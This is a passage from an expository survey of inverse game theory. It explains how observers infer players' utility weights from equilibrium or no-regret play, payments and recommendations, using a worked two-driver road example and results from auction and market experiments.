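where the primes mark the second game. With three or more actions, longer sequences of games add further conditions. In their matching pennies experiment, the pooled data violated QRE, but the test could not reject it for over half of the individual subjects. They assumed that each subject's utility was the money they won. When the utilities are weighted sums of features, the inequality becomes a limit on the weights, and for the drivers it is the one that gave 47 minutes.

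Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, assume neither the utilities nor the shape of the errors. Their idea is to hold one player's payoffs fixed and vary the opponent's. Suppose roadworks delay only Driver 2's back road. Driver 1's minutes and litres stay the same, but Driver 2 takes the highway with a different probability p. For Driver 1, the highway's advantage is

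(10w_t − w_f) − p(20w_t + w_f),

which is a straight line in p. If Driver 1's behaviour doesn't follow the line in the way that logit errors would produce, the departure reveals the true shape of the errors. The observer still has to fix their location and scale, though with suitable payoffs the data can determine the location too. Repeating the exercise with different payoffs for Driver 1 should reveal the same shape, and if it doesn't, the observer can reject QRE. Hoelzemann and colleagues also show that the errors may depend on a player's own payoffs, so long as they don't depend on the opponent's.

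In their own matching pennies experiment, the data strongly rejected the logit formula. Very small and very large errors were more common than it implies, and moderate ones were rarer. The test rejected quantal response behaviour for 70 per cent of participants under conventional assumptions, but for only 30 per cent when utilities and errors were flexible. In their simulations, a test built on the wrong assumptions could reject QRE more than 90 per cent of the time when players were in one.

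Participants' errors were also biased toward whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. An observer who assumes that errors average zero would mistake this habit for a preference. If the drivers took the back road partly out of habit, for example, the logit estimate would overstate how much they care about fuel. The observer could add the habit as a third unknown and estimate it from a third kind of day. Researchers who fit such models to language models have added other mistakes, such as limited planning and occasional lapses, and each addition requires more variation in the games.

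## Choosing the weights that leave players least to gain by deviating

An observer who has no theory of why players make mistakes can still measure how much utility players lose by making them. For any proposed weights, the observer adds up what each player could have gained by deviating alone, and chooses the weights that make this total smallest. If the feasible set contains any weights, the total can reach zero. If the set is empty, the observer still finds the weights under which the observed play comes closest to equilibrium.

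### The two drivers with and without roadworks

When the drivers take the highway on 25 per cent of ordinary days and 50 per cent of roadworks days, the feasible set is empty, because exact equilibrium requires a litre to be worth four minutes on ordinary days and 6.7 minutes on roadworks days.

Fix w_t at 1, so that w_f is the value of a litre in minutes. When w_f is between 4 and 6.7, the highway is the worse road on ordinary days and the better one on roadworks days. A driver could therefore gain an average of

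A driver would gain 0.25 × (1.25w_f − 5) on ordinary days by never taking the highway, and 0.5 × (10 − 1.5w_f) on roadworks days by always taking it.

Raising w_f by one minute per litre adds 0.31 minutes to the first gain and subtracts 0.75 from the second, so their sum falls until w_f reaches 6.7. Above 6.7, the highway is the worse road on both kinds of day, and both gains grow. The best value is therefore 6.7 minutes per litre, at which each driver could still gain 0.83 minutes by deviating, all of it on ordinary days.

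Adding up the gains is only one way to measure closeness to equilibrium. The table shows what the observer would conclude from others.

| The observer minimises | Minutes per litre | Gain left on ordinary days | Gain left on roadworks days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gains | 6.7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared gains | 6.3 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Larger of the two gains | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Squared error in predicted highway use | 5.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

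The last row compares the drivers' behaviour with the equilibrium in which both take the highway equally often. Nothing in the data favours one row over another, so an observer who chooses a measure must still assume something about mistakes. Squaring the gains, for example, treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones.

### Equilibrium with continuous actions

Firms choose prices and outputs from a continuous range, so each has infinitely many possible deviations. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, handled such games with variational inequalities. Let x list every player's action, and let F(x) list what each player would lose, per unit, by raising their own action slightly. The actions x* solve the variational inequality if

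⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

This means no player can gain by a small permitted change. A firm whose price is below a legal cap can move it either way, so its marginal revenue from a price rise must be zero. A firm at the cap may want to charge more, so the condition requires only that it would not gain by charging less. If each player's utility is concave in their own action, larger changes cannot help either, so the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

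In the inverse problem, the observer knows the actions x̂ and looks for F. Bertsimas and colleagues allow each observation a gap ε, so that the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition may fall to −ε, and choose the parameters that make the gaps small. If F is linear in the weights, so is each condition. There is one condition for every feasible x, but duality replaces them with a short list. In a road network, the gap is the drivers' total travel time minus what it would be if everyone took the fastest route and the time to drive each road stayed the same.

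Bertsimas and colleagues want a model that predicts well and do not claim that it reflects reality. They prove that a new observation from the same source will, on average, be almost as close to equilibrium under the fitted model as the observations used to fit it. Predicting the actions themselves requires strong monotonicity, which means roughly that the incentive to return to equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. If γ is the constant of proportionality, actions with a gap of ε are within √(ε/γ) of an exact equilibrium.

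One test of the method used a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 roads. The method estimated how congestion raises travel costs from simulated traffic counts with errors of up to 10 per cent. The estimated curve was close to the true one, and the predicted traffic was off by about 5.5 per cent on average.

### Choosing the centre of the feasible set

When many weights fit exactly, they all have a gap of zero, and the observer needs another way to choose. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the incenter, the weight vector that makes the largest angle with the nearest boundary of the feasible set. They took the idea from *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023), which developed it for a single decision-maker. Each boundary comes from an observation,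 so small errors in the data move the boundaries slightly, and the incenter still fits after larger shifts than any other choice would allow.

An alternative is the circumcenter, which minimises the largest angle to any vector in the set and so protects against the worst possible true weights. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that finding it is intractable in general, whereas the incenter is the solution of a convex problem. In the drivers' notation, the problem is to

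minimise ‖w‖ subject to ⟨r_f, w⟩ + ‖r_f‖ ≤ 0 for every deviation f.

The constraint keeps w at least one unit away from every boundary. The shortest vector that satisfies it points in the direction farthest from its nearest boundary.

The incenter depends on the units of the features. Suppose the drivers always take different roads, which is consistent with a litre being worth anything from zero to ten minutes. With time in minutes and fuel in litres, the feasible vectors make angles of 0 to 84 degrees with the time axis. The middle direction is at 42 degrees, or 0.9 minutes per litre. If the observer measures fuel in tenths of a litre, the angles run from 0 to 45 degrees, and the middle direction corresponds to 4.1 minutes per litre. The drivers' behaviour is the same in both cases, so the incenter is a sensible estimate only if the observer has a reason for choosing those units.

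If no weights fit, Cui and colleagues turn the left-hand side of the constraint into a loss. They take its largest value over all deviations, average this over the observations and add a penalty for long weight vectors. All-zero weights no longer give zero loss, because the margin ‖r_f‖ remains when w is zero. For one driver on the two kinds of day, with a small enough penalty, the best weights are about (0.77, 5.2), which again makes a litre worth 6.7 minutes.

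Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated price competition between two firms and output competition between three. They scaled the true and estimated parameters to a common size and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 0.66 for price competition, against 0.98 for the best earlier method, and 0.56 for output competition, against 1.09. These figures come from a version of the method that also used the fact that the games were monotone, but the basic version beat the earlier methods too. The error is still large. If the scaled vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.66 means an angle of about 39 degrees between the true and estimated parameters. Players' mistakes can't explain this error, because the simulated firms played equilibria computed from the true parameters.

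### A contest between weights and deviations

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, treat the search for weights as a game between two imaginary opponents. A stabiliser chooses the weights w to make the observed play x look like an equilibrium, and a destabiliser chooses a deviation y_i for each player to show that it isn't:

min over w, max over y, of Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x_−i | w) − u_i(x | w)].

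If the observed play is an equilibrium under some weights, the weights that minimize the players' total gain from deviating are exactly those that make the play an equilibrium. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this gain and the deviations slightly to increase it. After the last round, it averages the weights from all rounds. When utilities are smooth, concave in each player's own action and linear in the weights, the algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the total gain below ε.

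Goktas and colleagues point out that the set of weights that explain observed play can be convex even when the set of equilibria is not. The two drivers have one equilibrium in which Driver 1 takes the highway and another in which Driver 2 does, but tossing a coin each is generally not an equilibrium. The weights that explain any one of these patterns still form a single interval.

The same formulation covers games with several steps if the observer has a simulator that can show what would follow from a deviation. The bound on the number of rounds is still polynomial, but it is weak because it grows with the tenth power of 1/ε, so halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand.

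When the observer sees only a summary of play, such as market prices, Goktas and colleagues search for weights and an equilibrium together, penalising both the players' gains from deviating and the mismatch with the observed summary. This problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally best. On Spanish electricity prices, the method had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. However, according to the dates in the paper, the test period includes the last year of the training data.

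### The suboptimality loss

The loss proposed by Feik and colleagues is the quantity that the destabiliser maximises, averaged over N observations:

ℓ_sub(w) = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_i max over y_i of ⟨u_i(y_i, x̂_−i) − u_i(x̂), w⟩,

where x̂ is the play in observation j. It is zero exactly when nobody could gain by deviating in any observation. For a fixed deviation, the inner product is linear in w. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so any local minimum is also a global one. For the two drivers with w_t = 1, the loss is a line that bends at 4 and at 6.7 minutes per litre.

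To minimise the loss, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Find each player's best response to the others' observed actions under the current weights.
2. Subtract the features of what the player really did from the features of the best response, and average the differences.
3. Reduce the weight on features that the best responses would have improved, increase the weight on those they would have worsened, and restore the normalisation.

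At weights (1, 4), for example, a driver's best response on roadworks days is always to take the highway, which would save an average of 5 minutes and burn an extra 0.75 litres. The drivers did not do this, so the observer should put less weight on time and more on fuel. The observer never has to compute an equilibrium.

Feik and colleagues compare their loss with two others. The first, the inverse variational inequality loss, is Bertsimas and colleagues' gap. The second, the predictability loss, is the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium under the proposed weights. It measures forecasting error directly, but minimising it is usually intractable because the observer must find equilibria for every set of weights.

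A single firm shows how the three losses differ. Suppose it chooses an output x between 0 and 1, its utility is 0.5x − x²/2, and the observer records 0.6 when the best output is 0.5. The predictability loss is the squared distance between these outputs, 0.1² = 0.01. The suboptimality loss is what the firm would gain by moving to 0.5, which is 0.005. The variational inequality loss is what the firm would gain by moving to zero output if the slope of its utility stayed at −0.1, its value at 0.6. That is 0.06, twelve times the suboptimality loss.

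Feik and colleagues prove that in general

(μ − L/2) ℓ_pred ≤ ℓ_sub ≤ ℓ_VI,

where μ is the strong monotonicity constant of the game and L limits how quickly the slope of each player's utility can change. If μ is greater than L/2, the observed actions must be close to a predicted equilibrium whenever the suboptimality loss is small. For games with quadratic utilities, they replace μ − L/2 with a constant that is at least as large.

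This partly answers an older objection. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) showed that two earlier methods for a single decision-maker, including one based on variational inequalities, may fail to approach the right parameters however much noisy data the observer collects. These methods minimise lost utility, but the noise causes errors in the recorded actions. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) still listed as unknown whether minimising the suboptimality loss controls errors in predicted decisions. The new bound shows that it does for strongly monotone games, although μ depends on the fitted weights and could be small.

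The bound doesn't cover the two drivers. If one takes the highway more often, the other has more reason to avoid it, which pushes them away from the equilibrium in which they behave alike. At 6.7 minutes per litre, each driver in that equilibrium takes the highway on 12.5 per cent of ordinary days, half the observed share, although neither could gain more than 0.83 minutes by deviating from observed play. There are also two equilibria in which the drivers always take different roads. The suboptimality and variational inequality losses are identical here because a driver's expected utility is linear in the probability of taking the highway.

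### Noisy output competition

Feik and colleagues tested their loss on simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. The simulation had 20 firms and seven markets, and each firm could sell in only some of the markets. The unknown parameters described demand and the firms' costs. In each of 50 randomly generated games, Feik and colleagues computed equilibria under varying demand, added noise to the outputs, and used 20 of these noisy observations to estimate the parameters.

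With almost no noise, minimising either the suboptimality loss or the variational inequality loss gave nearly perfect predictions for new demand conditions. Once the noise reached about 5 per cent of the size of the outputs, the variational inequality method's error rose sharply, while the suboptimality method's error grew much more gradually. With high noise, more data improved the suboptimality method but made the variational inequality method worse.

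Feik and colleagues explain that the variational inequality method can reduce its loss on inconsistent data by choosing parameters that make utility nearly flat, so that every output looks almost equally good. In their experiment, the method's estimate of μ fell sharply at about the noise level where its predictions failed. The suboptimality method measures the gain from a complete best response, which also depends on the curvature of utility away from the recorded output.

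The experiment is a good test of robustness to measurement error, but it is weaker evidence about imperfect players, because the simulated firms were in exact equilibrium and only the records were wrong. Real firms might make systematic mistakes, such as always producing too much, and no loss of this kind can distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference.

### Fixing the scale of the weights

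Without normalisation, all-zero weights would always minimise the suboptimality loss, and an algorithm could keep lowering the loss just by shrinking the weights. Weights that fit exactly have zero loss at any scale, but if no weights fit exactly, the choice of normalisation can change which weights minimise the loss. Suppose the observer sees three ordinary days for every roadworks day and adds up one driver's gains over the four days.

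| Normalisation | Total gain at 4 minutes per litre | Total gain at 6.7 | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_t = 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| w_t + w_f = 1, fuel in litres | 0.40 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| w_t + w_f = 1, fuel in tenths of a litre | 1.43 | 1.50 | 4 |

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 favours 6.7, because a larger weight on fuel leaves less for time, which shrinks every gain from deviating in these units. Measuring fuel in smaller units weakens this effect and reverses the choice. Fixing w_t at 1 is easier to interpret, because the observer then minimises lost minutes, but it assumes that drivers care about time.

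Normalisation may also fail to exclude useless answers. If the observer includes a term for the noise from the other driver's car, which a driver cannot reduce by changing roads, putting all the weight on that term gives a loss of zero, lower than that of any realistic set of weights. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* identifies the same weakness in single-agent problems, where any parameters that make the objective zero also make the suboptimality loss zero.

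### Small losses and wrong weights

A loss of zero does not guarantee that the observer has found the true weights. Goktas and colleagues generated 500 games for each of several types and checked how often their algorithm recovered the true parameters. Three of the types were Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets buy goods from sellers. The algorithm had to infer both the buyers' budgets and how they valued the goods.

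| Game | True parameters recovered | Average total gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Market where buyers treat goods as substitutes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market where buyers need goods in fixed proportions | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Market where buyers spend fixed shares of their budget on each good | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Output competition between two firms | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Price competition between two firms | 78% | 0.0011 |

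When the buyers treated goods as substitutes, the observed play was close to equilibrium under the estimated parameters, but the estimates were wrong in 88 per cent of games. In the price competition games, which have a single equilibrium, the estimates were wrong in 22 per cent. Goktas and colleagues note that the true parameters can be identified only if each set of parameters has its own equilibrium, which is rare.

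An observer can also mistake an assumption about the form of utility for a finding. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated 250 observations of two firms setting prices. When they assumed the correct formula for demand, their method recovered the true marginal revenue curves with no gap. When they allowed any smooth curve, it found a different one that also left no gap, as did a wide range of others. An equilibrium price below the cap shows where marginal revenue crosses zero but not how steeply, and more observations of the same kind would not help.

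They therefore recommend calculating how much the estimate can vary while the gaps stay near their minimum. For the Sioux Falls roads, the range was narrow. For the two drivers, with equal numbers of ordinary and roadworks days and w_t held at 1, the estimate ranges from 4.8 to 7.5 minutes per litre if the total gain can be up to twice its minimum.

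## Replacing equilibrium with learning, and paying agents to reveal their utilities

Measuring how much players could gain by deviating still treats equilibrium as the standard, but agents in a changing market may never come close to it. For example, search engines auction advertising positions for every query, and advertisers keep revising their bids as rivals come and go. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) make the weaker assumption that, over the whole period, an agent does almost as well as it would have done by repeating the best single action.

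An agent whose average shortfall tends to zero is a no-regret learner. This shortfall is measured only against constant deviations, such as "always take the highway", whereas a correlated equilibrium also rules out gains from switches that depend on the recommended action. Players in a Nash or correlated equilibrium therefore have no regret in this sense, but players whose play never converges can also have no regret. Simple rules are enough to make an agent a no-regret learner, such as choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its total past payoff. Under such rules, total regret after T rounds grows only like √T.

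### Reading a bidder's value from its regret

Nekipelov and colleagues study the generalised second-price auction, in which higher bids win better positions and more clicks. For each click, advertisers pay the lowest bid that would have kept their position. The search engine knows the bids, clicks and costs, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser. Utility is v × clicks − cost. To test a candidate value, the observer reruns the recorded auctions with a fixed alternative bid b and calculates the extra clicks, ΔP(b), and the extra cost, ΔC(b). The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

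v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every bid b.

Suppose an advertiser's changing bids brought 100 clicks for €50 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for €74, so the extra clicks would have cost €1.20 each. A lower fixed bid would have brought 70 clicks for €26, saving 80 cents for each click given up. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between 80 cents and €1.20. If the observer allows €6 of regret for the week, the range widens to between 60 cents and €1.50.

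Each alternative bid rules out the pairs (v, ε) on one side of a straight line, so the remaining pairs form a convex set. The set's boundary gives the range of possible values at each level of regret, and its lowest point gives the value that requires the least regret. If the higher bid would have cost only €62, the extra clicks would have cost 60 cents each, and the advertiser would have some regret at every value. The lowest point would then be a value of 72 cents with a regret of €2.40.

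The weaker assumption requires little extra data. If clicks and costs change gradually with the bid, the distance between the estimated and true sets shrinks at a rate of (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of sampled auctions. A comparable method that assumes equilibrium has a rate of N^(−1/3).

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. All nine changed their bids frequently, which suggested that they used bidding software. Each account had many listings with separate bids. For each listing, the researchers estimated the advertiser's value as the one that gave the smallest relative regret, meaning the share of the best fixed bid's utility that the advertiser had missed. In a typical account, about 30 per cent of listings had almost no regret, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. Average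 bids were about 60 per cent of the estimated values.

Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the listings with high regret were still in a learning phase. But choosing the value that minimises regret makes the advertisers look as competent as possible, so their real regret may have been higher. The data also didn't include the advertisers' true values, so there was no way to check the estimates.

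### A test against known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check regret-based estimates against the true values because they had set those values themselves in an experiment. The 120 participants bid in groups of five in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. Each person was randomly assigned a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half the groups used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule. The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best.

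The players didn't converge to an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on. Only 13 per cent of the GSP auctions met the equilibrium conditions that one standard method assumes. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each game as a learning phase and compared estimates from the second half with the true values.

| Auction rule | Method | Root-mean-square error, relative to true value |
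|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| GSP | Least regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Average bid as a best response to rivals' bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.60% |

The regret method did as well as the others while making weaker assumptions, though in the GSP auctions only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. An error of about a quarter is still large, and most of it came from the players with low values. Players with the lowest value missed out on more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest missed out on less than 6 per cent. In the VCG auctions, the regret method's error was about 40 per cent for the lowest value and 13 per cent for the highest.

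Players with low values bid too much. The values were assigned at random, so differences in personality or education can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players were frustrated at ending up in the worst positions and kept trying to win. An observer who assumes that bidders care only about profit will mistake a wish to win for a high value per click. In the GSP auctions, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average.

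Nisan and Noti significantly reduced the error by using the whole regret curve instead of only its lowest point. They averaged all candidate values, giving more weight to those with less regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) develops the idea with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises, much as the logit formula gives low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility.

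Another approach is to model what else bidders want. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that methods based on no-regret learning predicted bids on Bing better than equilibrium methods did. The predictions improved further when the model allowed for bidders who also care about being visible. Economists have also used no-regret learning outside advertising. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) estimated sellers' costs from prices in an online marketplace for used smartphones, and found lower markups than on centralised platforms.

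### Why raising a payment until the agent switches can fail

All these methods rely on whatever the agents happen to do. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer, called the principal, can intervene by sending private signals and paying each agent an amount that depends on the agent's action. The agents may use any learning algorithm whose total regret stays below C√T for some constant C.

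The principal can use binary search to find the payment at which the agent switches actions, paying for the action the agent likes less and raising or lowering the payment after each response. This works if the agent responds only to the current payment, but a learner also responds to past ones.

Suppose a minute is worth 10 cents to each driver and a litre 40 cents, so that a litre is again worth four minutes. While Driver 2 stays on the back road, the highway is worth 60 cents a day more to Driver 1. After 100 days without payments, the highway's total is €60 ahead. If the city then offers €1 a day for taking the back road, the back road becomes better by 40 cents a day, but a driver who chooses the road with the best total so far will take 150 days to switch. A city that stopped after a month would wrongly conclude that the highway was worth more than €1 a day extra.

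Another problem arises when an agent has changed actions at the right moments and earned more than any fixed action would have. If it is K units ahead, the no-regret assumption does not constrain its behaviour over roughly the next K rounds.

### A zero-sum game between the principal and the driver

Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by having the principal play a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent wants to maximise its utility plus payment, and the principal chooses payments to minimise the same total. To keep the principal from simply paying nothing, the payments for the agent's m actions must average 1. Each must lie between 0 and 2, in units large enough that the agent's utilities differ by at most 1. The principal then follows these steps:

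1. Offer a payment of 1 for every action.
2. Observe the agent's action, or the probabilities with which it chose among its actions.
3. Reduce the payment for each action by a small step η times its probability, then adjust the payments so that they satisfy the limits again.
4. Repeat for T rounds and average the payments offered for each action.

The average payments approach 1 − u, where u is the agent's utility with its mean over actions subtracted, so the more the agent likes an action, the lower its average payment ends up. The principal doesn't need to know u to run the procedure, because step 3 uses only the agent's observed behaviour.

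For Driver 1, let one unit be €2. While Driver 2 stays on the back road, Driver 1's utilities, after subtracting their mean, are 30 cents for the highway and −30 cents for the back road. The city starts by paying €2 for either road. With T = 10,000 days and the step size √(m/T) that Zhang and colleagues use, the city lowers the highway payment and raises the back-road payment by 1.4 cents each day that Driver 1 takes the highway. After about three weeks on the highway, the back road pays 60 cents more, so Driver 1 finds the two roads equally attractive.

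A learner will probably keep taking the highway past this point, because it has done better so far. The payments then overshoot, the driver eventually changes road, and the payments swing back. The daily payments may never settle, but their averages approach €1.70 for the highway and €2.30 for the back road. The difference of 60 cents is what an empty highway is worth to the driver.

The reason is that both sides have little regret:

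- The principal could have paid €1.70 and €2.30 every day, which would have given the driver a total of €2 a day on either road. Since the principal has little regret, the driver's real average can't be much above €2.
- The driver could have taken the highway every day, or the back road every day. Since the driver has little regret, neither would have earned much more than the driver did.
- The average payment for the highway therefore can't be much above €1.70, nor the average for the back road much above €2.30. Together they must equal €4, so neither can be much below its limit either.

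"Much" here means the two sides' combined regret divided by T. If the driver's total regret over the 10,000 days is at most €200, the standard bound for the principal's method puts each average within 5 cents of its target. Halving the error takes four times as many days.

The city can then repeat the procedure with Driver 2 on the highway. Sharing it costs Driver 1 an extra ten minutes and two litres, or €1.80, so the average payments approach €2.90 for the highway and €1.10 for the back road. The two differences give

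10w_t − w_f = 60 and 10w_t + 2w_f = 180,

and the solution is 10 cents a minute and 40 cents a litre. When the drivers always took different roads, watching them showed only that a litre was worth between zero and ten minutes.

### Several agents, signals and the number of rounds

The city needs Driver 2 to keep to one road while it learns about Driver 1. It signals the required road to Driver 2 and pays €4 for taking it. Leaving aside the lost payment, Driver 2 could gain at most €2 by taking another road, so each day of disobedience adds at least €2 to that driver's regret, and the regret bound keeps such days rare. The city sends Driver 1 a different signal, which means that it is learning this driver's utility. With more agents, the principal repeats this for each agent and each combination of the others' actions.

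The method assumes that agents have little regret on the days with each signal, considered separately. Without signals, agents could accumulate more utility than any fixed action would have given them while the principal was learning about somebody else. Once the principal started learning about them, they could then behave in any way for a long time without violating the assumption.

Let n be the number of agents and M the number of joint actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal can learn every utility to within ε in a number of rounds that is polynomial in M and C, divided by ε². They also prove that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, because an agent with average regret C/√T could behave throughout as if its utilities were slightly different. Any method also needs at least on the order of nM log(1/ε) / log M rounds, since there are about nM utilities to learn and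 the principal sees only one joint action per round.

The more recent *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) brings back binary search, starting each test with a new signal, or context, for which the agent has no history. The method assumes that agents learn separately in each context. Given a range that contains the required payment, the principal tests two payments, one a quarter and one three-quarters of the way along it. The principal concludes that a payment is roughly high enough if the agent takes the paid action in at least three-quarters of the rounds, and roughly too low if the agent takes it in at most a quarter. One test may be inconclusive because its payment is too close to the required one, but the other payment is then far enough away to give a clear result.

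With one agent, every pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth. Narrower ranges need longer tests, so the last few take most of the time. The total for n agents is of order

M n³ C² / ε²,

which grows only in proportion to M, whereas the proof in Zhang and colleagues' paper has terms in M² and M³. Even so, for seven drivers with four routes each, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 500 million rounds, before any constant factor. Known features would reduce the work considerably. Two arrangements of traffic were enough for Driver 1 because only two weights were unknown.

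Yorulmaz and Başar also cover games with several steps, in which the principal sees only the path of play. The principal pays agents to follow a prescribed plan except at the decision it is testing. If play seldom reaches that decision, the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching it.

### What remains unknown and what the payments cost

Payments set the scale that equilibrium play leaves undetermined, because they show how much money makes up for a lost minute. The city could find that one driver would pay twice as much as another to avoid the same delay. That wouldn't prove that the first driver suffers more, since a euro may matter less to someone rich.

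They still reveal nothing about amounts that an agent's own action can't affect, such as the noise from the other driver's car.

The cost is substantial. In the example, the city pays Driver 1 about €2 a day and Driver 2 €4 a day for one traffic arrangement. At one round a day, 10,000 rounds would take 27 years and cost about €60,000. These figures come from worst-case guarantees, and drivers who learn quickly would need less time. An auction that runs every second would complete 10,000 rounds in under three hours.

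Zhang and colleagues show that choosing payments cleverly doesn't always avoid this expense. They construct games in which one agent has a favourite action that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant. The principal learns about the others only in rounds when it pays this agent at least one unit to do something else, so the total payment is at least proportional to the number of rounds needed to learn about them.

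### Steering agents towards a better outcome

A principal might accept these costs if it could use what it learned. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) had shown how to steer learners towards a chosen equilibrium when the principal already knows their utilities. The principal pays agents a small bonus for the intended action and compensates them when others depart from the plan, so each agent always does best by following it. A fixed total budget is not enough over a long period, because the learners' total regret may grow to exceed it, but the average payment per round can shrink to zero. For some equilibria in which agents randomise, the principal must also advise them on what to play.

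The later method first learns the utilities, then uses a linear program to find the plan of recommendations and payments that maximizes the principal's objective minus the payments, and finally steers the agents to that plan. The principal's average result comes within a constant times T^(−1/4) of this optimum. Against some no-regret learners, even a principal who knew every utility from the start could not do better in the long run.

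Suppose the city knows from a survey about the noise in the earlier example, which made splitting up worse for the pair than both taking the back road. If a minute is worth 10 cents, splitting up costs the pair €9.00 a day, and both taking the back road costs them €7.60. Either driver would save 60 cents by switching to the empty highway, so keeping both off it would take payments of €1.20 a day.

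The city does better by advising the drivers. On 60 per cent of days it recommends the back road to both, on 20 per cent it sends only the first driver to the highway, and on 20 per cent only the second. A driver told to take the back road then expects the highway to be empty with probability three-quarters. Switching to the highway would gain the driver 60 cents if it is empty and lose €1.80 otherwise, so the expected gain is exactly zero. With a tiny bonus for obeying, the pair's average cost falls to €8.16. The city could design this plan only because it had learned both the 60-cent gain and the €1.80 loss.

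Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in games with several steps. As the number of rounds grows, play approaches the principal's best equilibrium and the average payment falls to zero.

### Observers who cannot pay

Most observers can't change people's incentives. A city can charge tolls and a platform can offer discounts, but an economist with only last year's records can do neither. Roadworks and speed limits also change incentives, but the observer can't choose when they happen or how large their effect is. A principal who can pay agents must still assume that payments simply add to utility and that agents don't accept losses now to mislead the principal.

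*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) uses only recommendations that agents are free to ignore. A moderator announces the probabilities with which it draws its recommendations, tells each agent privately what to do, and watches who disobeys. Suppose it tells Driver 1 to take the back road, when the announced probabilities imply that Driver 2 is on the highway with probability p. Driver 1 gains by disobeying if 60(1 − p) > 180p, that is, if p is below one quarter. By varying p, the moderator can find this threshold and learn that, compared with taking the back road, Driver 1 loses three times as much on a shared highway as it gains on an empty one. This implies that a litre is worth four minutes to Driver 1, but without payments the moderator can't tell how many cents a litre or a minute is worth.

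With more than two actions, what the moderator learns depends on how agents disobey. If they always switch to their best action, the moderator may never see how the other actions compare. Alanqary and colleagues construct two games, with four actions for one player, whose utilities differ by more than scale and strategic equivalence, but in which agents respond to every recommendation in the same way. If agents might choose any action at least as good as the recommended one, the moderator can compare actions in pairs. In almost all games without weakly dominated actions, it can then learn the utilities up to scale and strategic equivalence.

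This takes on the order of nmM log(1/ε) different sets of recommendation probabilities, where m is the largest number of actions any agent has. As ε shrinks, this number grows much more slowly than the 1/ε² required with learners, because these agents respond immediately to the announced probabilities, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. They must also expect everyone else to follow the recommendations, and a driver who has often seen others ignore them would have little reason to expect that.

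## What the choice of utility features decides

The city's payments implied that Driver 1 values a minute at 10 cents and a litre of fuel at 40 cents, assuming drivers care only about time and fuel. If every highway trip also caused 15 cents' worth of stress, the same payments would imply 10.5 cents a minute and 30 cents a litre. In all the methods described so far, the inferred weights depend on which features the observer includes.

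### Games with vector payoffs

Game theorists studied such features long before anyone tried to infer weights for them. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, Shapley (1956) considered two players whose payoffs are amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, with unknown relative values. The published version (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) traces the problem to Rigby's operations research group, which was analysing a combat situation where each pair of strategies both delayed a moving force and caused it losses. There had to be some exchange ratio between delay and losses, but the group failed completely to estimate it and instead solved the game for several arbitrary ratios.

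Shapley worked out what can be said without the ratio. In a weak equilibrium, no player has a deviation that improves every component of their payoff. In a strong equilibrium, no player can even improve one component without worsening another. Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, state the main result for any number of players. When more of every feature is better, it becomes

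weak equilibria of the vector-valued game = ⋃ NE(w_1, …, w_n).

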